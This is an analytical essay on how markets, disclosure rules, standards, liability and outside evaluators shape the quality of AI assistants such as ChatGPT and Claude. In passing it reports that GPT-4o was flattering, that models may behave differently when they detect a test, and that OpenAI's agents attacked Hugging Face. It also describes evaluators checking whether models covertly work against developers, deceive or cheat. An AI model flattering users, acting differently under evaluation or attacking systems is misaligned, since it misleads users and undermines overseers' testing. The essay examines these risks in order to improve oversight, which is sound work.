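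On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. Users planned demonstrations outside its headquarters (PiunikaWeb, 2026), and some tried to build their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

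OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one user in twelve paid, as in December 2026, 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of subscribers. OpenAI may also have had reasons besides low use to retire the model, since it was facing eight lawsuits over it, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

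In a study of 1,482 posts from the protest campaign, about 27% showed attachment to the model, while about 13% mentioned depending on it for work. Any business customer would recognise the second group's complaint, because a new model can break a routine that worked with the old one.

The model these users fought to keep was known for pleasing people. The two episodes fit the laboratory evidence that people want some agreement but object to too much. In both, OpenAI responded quickly to customers, but those customers had noticed the assistant's manner. We cannot tell from either episode whether customers would have forced the company to correct a hidden rise in wrong medical answers.

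### What ChatGPT's falling share measures

ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell below half for the first time in March 2026, according to an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower (2026). The firm counts unique users of each assistant's app and website. Other measures give ChatGPT a much larger share:

| What is counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique users of apps and websites, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
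| App and web sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The first row comes from Sensor Tower data reported in TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*, and the second from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Someone who opens ChatGPT 50 times a month and Gemini once counts as one user of each in the first row, but as 50 ChatGPT sessions and one Gemini session in the second.

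An assistant's share of users can fall without anyone leaving. Sensor Tower appears to calculate shares from the sum of each assistant's users, so a person who uses two assistants counts twice. If 100 people all use ChatGPT and 60 of them also start using Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 62.5%, even though all 100 still use it. ChatGPT's rivals grew faster, but it still gained roughly 300 million weekly users during 2026, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

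Default placement explains some of that growth. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, attributes Gemini's gains to its placement on Android phones and in Google's other services. People may start using an assistant because it is already on their phone, without comparing it with others.

The clearest case of customers leaving an AI assistant was over politics. In early 2026 OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, while Anthropic declined a partnership with it. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then regained the lead, but by a smaller margin than before. In the week of 9–15 March, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the average rate, and many appeared to switch to Claude.

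This episode suggests that switching costs are not the main obstacle to disciplining AI companies. Many people changed assistants within days over something reported in the news. An assistant's error rate on questions about headaches rarely makes the news, and users would struggle to notice if it changed.

Quality probably contributed too, especially to Claude's growth, which Huang links to professional users. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also advertising heavily. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's US advertising spending was about nine times its level a year earlier, and Anthropic's was nearly 13 times. TechRadar lists prices and model capabilities among the reasons people switch, but market shares do not distinguish the effects of these from those of advertising, default placement and politics.

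Most people may not compare assistants. About one in five users of AI apps used more than one, according to data from the research firm Apptopia reported in Fortune (2026). The share was far higher in Awan and colleagues' survey of mostly daily users.

Even so, a competitor's faster growth can change what a company does. Gemini's monthly users grew by 30% between August and November 2025, about five times as fast as ChatGPT's. OpenAI then reportedly postponed its advertising plans to focus on a new model, according to ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*. If the report is right, competition pushed OpenAI to improve its product, though not necessarily in ways that users cannot see.

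### How developers choose models

Software developers can compare models more easily. Many of them buy access through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one connection and charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use there from January to April 2025. Developers adopted improved models quickly, and use of those models levelled off within a few weeks. Four popular apps, two for programming and two for chatting with characters, each used a mix of models.

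However, developers did not simply switch to whichever model scored best. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it took customers mainly from the previous Claude Sonnet and had no obvious effect on rivals. It remained popular even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper ($1.25 per million tokens, compared with $3) and scored higher on a programming test (72.9%, compared with 60.4%). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the test did not measure, but its brand or its fit with particular programming tools could also explain its popularity.

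A later study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), added data on firms that buy models through Microsoft. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of these firms did over 90% of their work with a single model. They seem to have tried several and settled on one, as a careful buyer would. However, firms that tried a few models out of curiosity and went back to their old one would look the same in the data.

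Leading models lost their position quickly. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 together had only a fifth of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. But some customers stayed. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggest that a model keeps customers when it is the first to solve their problem.

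### When price matters

The two research teams seem to disagree about how much price affects use. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed 100 trillion tokens and found that a model priced 10% lower had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut increased use by slightly more than 10%.

Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models, while Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model at different prices. A cheaper model is often a worse one, so its lower price does not make it much more popular. When developers know that quality is nearly the same, they respond to price far more strongly. The figure from Aubakirova and colleagues is also only a correlation.

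Developers also pay much more for some models than their test scores seem to justify. Models whose weights anyone can download cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet they handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Klein and Leffler's premium for a good reputation could explain this, but so could habit or unmeasured differences in quality. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so its customers may be unusual.

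Developers use models close to the best available for programming, but mostly use much weaker ones for role-play and translation. A programmer can see that code from a weak model fails its tests, while someone playing a character in a story may care more about style than intelligence. The reason for using weaker models in translation is less clear. They may translate well enough, or customers who cannot read the other language may not notice the mistakes.

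### Do expert buyers protect everyone else?

If programmers and large firms make companies improve their models, people who cannot judge quality may benefit too. In the drug example above, a company that made its assistant honest to win over the doctors who could recognize honesty also protected some of those who could not. But this works only if expert and ordinary customers get the same product.

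Customers who can judge an assistant's competence protect those who cannot, to some extent. Companies train one underlying model at great expense and use it in several products, so better reasoning developed for programmers can also improve an answer about a headache. A hospital that tests medical answers before choosing a supplier could help even more, because it checks the same kind of advice that ordinary users ask for.

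Companies can also adapt the version they offer to consumers. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI says in its *Model Release Notes* that a later consumer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, reflects users' feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow, which benchmarks often miss. These changes address qualities that ordinary users notice and a programmer's tests would not measure, but nothing in the notes indicates that the changes made answers less accurate.

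OpenAI also treated business customers differently when it retired GPT-4o. Firms could keep the model in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after ordinary subscribers lost it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could keep using it in their own software. Expert buyers can therefore get better terms that do not extend to other customers.

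Expert buyers also test only what they need. A firm that uses a model to extract dates from invoices will discover whether the dates are right, but it has no reason to check whether the model tells a frightened person to see a doctor. Ordinary users are therefore more likely to benefit from improvements in programming and general reasoning than from improvements in honesty in personal conversations.

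### Subscriptions, advertising and companionship

How a company charges affects whether it gains from a longer conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message costs a company one cent to answer. A subscriber pays $20 a month, advertisers pay two cents for each message from a free user, and a developer pays three cents per message.

| Messages per month | Profit from subscriber | Profit from free user with advertising | Profit from developer |
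|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $17 | $3 | $6 |
| 900 | $11 | $9 | $18 |

The company earns less from a subscriber when she writes more, as long as she keeps her subscription, but it earns more from free users and developers when they write more. Developers see the bill and can compare what the same finished job costs with different models. They may find it harder to tell whether a model needed all the reasoning it did before answering. Companies charge for those reasoning tokens too, which gives them an incentive to overtreat by having models reason more than the job requires.

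Subscriptions give companies a strong reason to keep paying customers. In June 2026, 13% of Claude's users had a paid plan, the highest share of any assistant, according to ifeng's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026) reported that Claude's app had 8% as many users as ChatGPT's but took in 21.8% as much money, or about 2.7 times as much per user. But subscribers can pay for warmth as well as accuracy. The people who persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o were subscribers, and many of them wanted its personality back.

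OpenAI introduced advertising to ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans in February 2026, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). By May, ChatGPT was showing more than seven times as many advertisements as in March, though still relatively few. Most early advertisers sold shopping, software, travel or financial services, and restrictions limited advertising for healthcare and gambling. The conflict of interest is therefore likely to be more direct when a user asks which laptop or bank account to choose than when she asks about a headache.

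There is little sign so far that advertising has made people use ChatGPT more. The number of sessions stayed roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026, a period that includes the first months of advertising, and began to rise only in July 2026. Many other things changed in that time, and advertising may still have been too small to affect how OpenAI designs the product. Usage figures also cannot show motives. In early 2026, users spent about 215 minutes a month with ChatGPT, 120 with Claude and 100 with Gemini, but people also spend longer with products they find useful.

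Subscriptions do less to restrain companies that sell companion apps, which offer conversation with an invented character or partner. Customers pay for the conversation, so a company that charges a flat fee must still make people want to return. Role-play accounted for more than half of the use of downloadable models on OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that success in this market may depend less on factual accuracy than on consistent characters and engaging dialogue. Competition may serve these customers well if they only want entertainment, but it protects them less when they start asking the same character for advice about their health or money.

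Companies' stated aims are hard to compare with what they reward in training. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe as well as whether users like them, but it has not published how much each counts. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* reports that Raphaël Raux, an economist who studies sycophancy at MIT, says there is little transparency about how developers adjust it or whether the adjustments help. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people tire of within a week, but someone can remain satisfied with bad pension advice for 20 years.

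## Disclosure, standards and liability rules for AI assistants

Lawmakers have written many rules for AI assistants since 2024, but few concern whether an answer is right. As of December 2026, the main laws in the European Union and California deal mostly with catastrophes, children, suicide and AI that users could mistake for a person. They do not set a minimum accuracy for general-purpose assistants or require developers to publish error rates.

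### What companies must disclose

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed several other parts of the Act but not this duty, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Companies must also mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a form that software can detect. For products on the market before August, this requirement began on 2 December.

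The EU AI Act's requirement that chatbots disclose they are AI helps a customer who might mistake a shop's chatbot for an employee. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about a headache already knows it is an AI, and the notice doesn't help her judge whether to believe it. The Act also makes developers of general-purpose models document how they built and tested them, but that documentation is for regulators and firms that build on the models. The public gets little more than a summary of the training data.

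California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to publish a report with each new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, through causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of control. If an assistant gave a thousand people bad advice about chest pain in separate conversations, the harm would not meet this definition. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why.

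Leading companies usually publish more than this in system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for instance, gives results for false statements and sycophancy. But each company chooses its own tests, so users cannot compare one company's figures with another's. The cards are also long and written mainly for researchers.

Some cards also describe tests by outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5 and let OpenAI review its report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the nonprofit had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions.

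### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started with "employee-like access". The team's six members have company laptops, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

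The other evaluators will publish reports on different terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's terms for METR, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
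|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Company's power to redact | Can require it in narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs | Can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
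| Other limits | Anthropic cannot veto publication | No use of what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can the evaluator discuss the redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

A developer with even narrow redaction rights can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, which makes the report itself something of a credence good.

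Some evidence supports that trust. Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Critics of the arrangement still see a possible conflict of interest, like those in financial auditing, and want stronger government supervision.

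OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Mowshowitz considers the evaluators credible and is glad the programme exists, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

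An ordinary user could do little with any of these reports, even without redactions. The evaluators mostly want to know whether models will escape control or deceive their developers. Transluce's work comes closest to a user's concerns, since a model that deceives or manipulates in tests may do the same to customers. But Transluce will judge how good OpenAI's tests are, which will not show whether ChatGPT or Gemini gives better advice about a pension. The reports could still help users indirectly if they lead journalists, large customers or regulators to pressure a company.

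### Minimum standards

Several laws already bar particular products or practices. Most of them leave accuracy alone.

| Rule | Applies | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Since February 2025 | Honesty, in extreme cases |
| EU ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 | Other harms |
| EU requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 | Reliability, among other things |
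| EU requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 | Reliability, among other things |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Since January 2026 | Suicide, protection of minors, posing as a human |
| California AB 489, on health care | Since January 2026 | Posing as a licensed clinician |
| Illinois law on AI therapy | Since August 2025 | Who may provide therapy |
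| Nevada AB 406, on mental health | Since July 2025 | Claims that an AI can provide mental health care |

The EU's ban on manipulation covers deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that flattered someone into a dangerous decision might break the ban, but ordinary flattery or a wrong answer rarely would. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

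The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems come closest to a reliability standard. These systems must be accurate enough for their purpose, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. But the Act counts a system as high-risk because of its intended use, for example in hiring, education or credit decisions, so a general-purpose assistant does not count as high-risk just because someone asks it about chest pain.

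Even these requirements are not yet in force, partly because the technical standards that would spell them out are unfinished. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers. Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems from the start. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only delayed the problem.

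Rules on medical products have a similar gap. The EU and the United States decide whether software is a medical device largely by what its maker intends it for. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant and tells people not to use it for diagnosis can therefore usually avoid the testing that a diagnostic app would need, however many people ask the assistant about their symptoms.

State laws on psychological advice regulate who provides the advice rather than its quality. Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy, even if a trial showed that a particular chatbot worked well. Nevada's law and California's AB 489 address only whether an assistant is honest about what it is. A chatbot that never claims to be a doctor can still confidently give the wrong drug dose.

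SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service, so whether it covers a general-purpose assistant depends on how a court reads the definition. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours. Legislators dropped an early provision restricting rewards designed to keep people talking, which was the one most directly aimed at competition for attention.

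China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable, but they set no minimum level of accuracy or reliability that an assistant must reach.

### Lawsuits and liability

Liability worked well in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, where the experiment's rules enforced it perfectly. But in court, a plaintiff has to show that the assistant's fault caused the harm.

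Eight American states avoided some of that difficulty by suing OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, which let a state argue that a company misled the public even if the state hasn't traced every individual injury. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and able to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages.

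These suits allege both sycophancy and bad medical advice, but the claims are not yet proven. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants industry-wide policies. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all of the alleged incidents may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has since found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

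Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and British Columbia in September. Dozens of private suits are also under way. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed one of the best known in 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

Suits over inaccuracy are rarer, and their results have varied. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warns users that ChatGPT can be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The passenger could prove the mistake because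 the airline's website stated the correct rule, but someone who gets bad advice about a headache seldom has such evidence.

The EU's revised product liability directive will make some claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone who lost money by following bad pension advice.

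The EU's current product liability directive also says that information is not a product, which could matter a great deal for AI assistants. Under the previous directive, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held in *Krone* (2021) that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that its assistant's answers are also information. A claimant could reply that the fault lies in the software that produced them.

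An American judge made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit against a company that makes companion chatbots. She let product liability claims about the app's design proceed, but not claims about the ideas expressed in it. By that reasoning, it might be easier to sue a company for designing an assistant to flatter people than for a single false answer.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act without waiting for a customer to be injured. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the tool had been only 53% accurate in a test on general text. Such enforcement protects buyers from false claims about reliability, but if a company advertises no accuracy figure, the commission has no such figure to challenge. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI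 and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

### Why a reliability standard is hard to write

A regulator that wanted to certify medical answers would first have to decide how many errors to allow. Suppose it permits fewer than one dangerous answer in 1,000 and wants 95% confidence that an assistant meets this standard. If the assistant makes no mistakes at all in the test, the number of questions *n* must satisfy:

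0.999^n ≤ 0.05

The test requires 2,995 questions and would also fail many good products. An assistant that gives one dangerous answer in 3,000, a third of the rate the standard allows, would make at least one mistake in the test about 63% of the time. To pass such assistants more reliably, the regulator would have to allow a few errors and ask many more questions.

The result also applies only to the version tested. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model more flattering, reached users within days, and a certificate for the previous version would not have covered it. Retesting is difficult because old questions become less useful. Published questions can end up in training data, and even secret ones pass through the company's computers during the test. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful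 external testing* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of outside evaluations. A regulator could reduce these problems by sampling answers from the live product, although it would then need to protect users' privacy.

Sycophancy is also hard to define, because users are sometimes right and an assistant should then agree with them. A sycophancy score can change a great deal depending on how answers that take no clear position are counted, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' data. Naveed and Fain's two-sided test does not require deciding who was right. But even when they told the assistant to put accuracy first, it sometimes sided with both people, and no regulator or professional body has set an acceptable rate. A company could also lower its score by making the assistant refuse to take sides, which would not help someone who needed to be told to apologise.

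### Audits, certificates and their cost

One proposal is for outside auditors to test a model for deception, sycophancy or dangerous advice before its release. Anthropic says that it and other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Apollo argues that testing only the finished model comes too late for some dangers, since the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. For people seeking medical advice, the finished model is the right thing to test, but someone also needs to check later updates.

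A useful audit needs more than access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stresses evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests matter especially for consumers, who need every assistant to be asked the same questions.

Voluntary certificates already exist, but they mostly cover a company's procedures. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems responsibly. Europe's first published standard under the AI Act also concerns quality management. A company can follow good procedures and still sell an assistant that is often wrong, so neither standard helps users much in choosing between products.

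SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers a stronger reason to seek certification. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified developers, who would then have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Developers would have had this incentive even if customers overlooked the certificates, as customers on the home-services platform overlooked licences. But certifiers that compete for developers' business may be lenient to win it, and an injured user would find it harder to sue a developer that had passed a weak test.

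Any compulsory audit also favours large companies, which can spread its cost over more users. If doctors charged $20 to mark each of 3,000 answers, a test would cost $60,000, and testing ten updates a year would cost $600,000. The European Commission's estimates for certain high-risk systems are lower, at €23,850 to €40,400 per system (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Even that could discourage a company with only a few hundred customers. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, customers can lose when a rule removes competitors.

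Lawmakers have responded by asking less of small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, and the Omnibus simplifies obligations for smaller organisations, as Philip Haynes explains in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Exemptions by size make sense for catastrophic risks, which come mainly from the most powerful models. They fit medical advice less well, since a small company can build a health chatbot on another company's model and give its few thousand users worse advice than ChatGPT would. A standard could instead apply to any product sold for medical advice, regardless of its maker's size, with public money paying for the smallest companies' testing.
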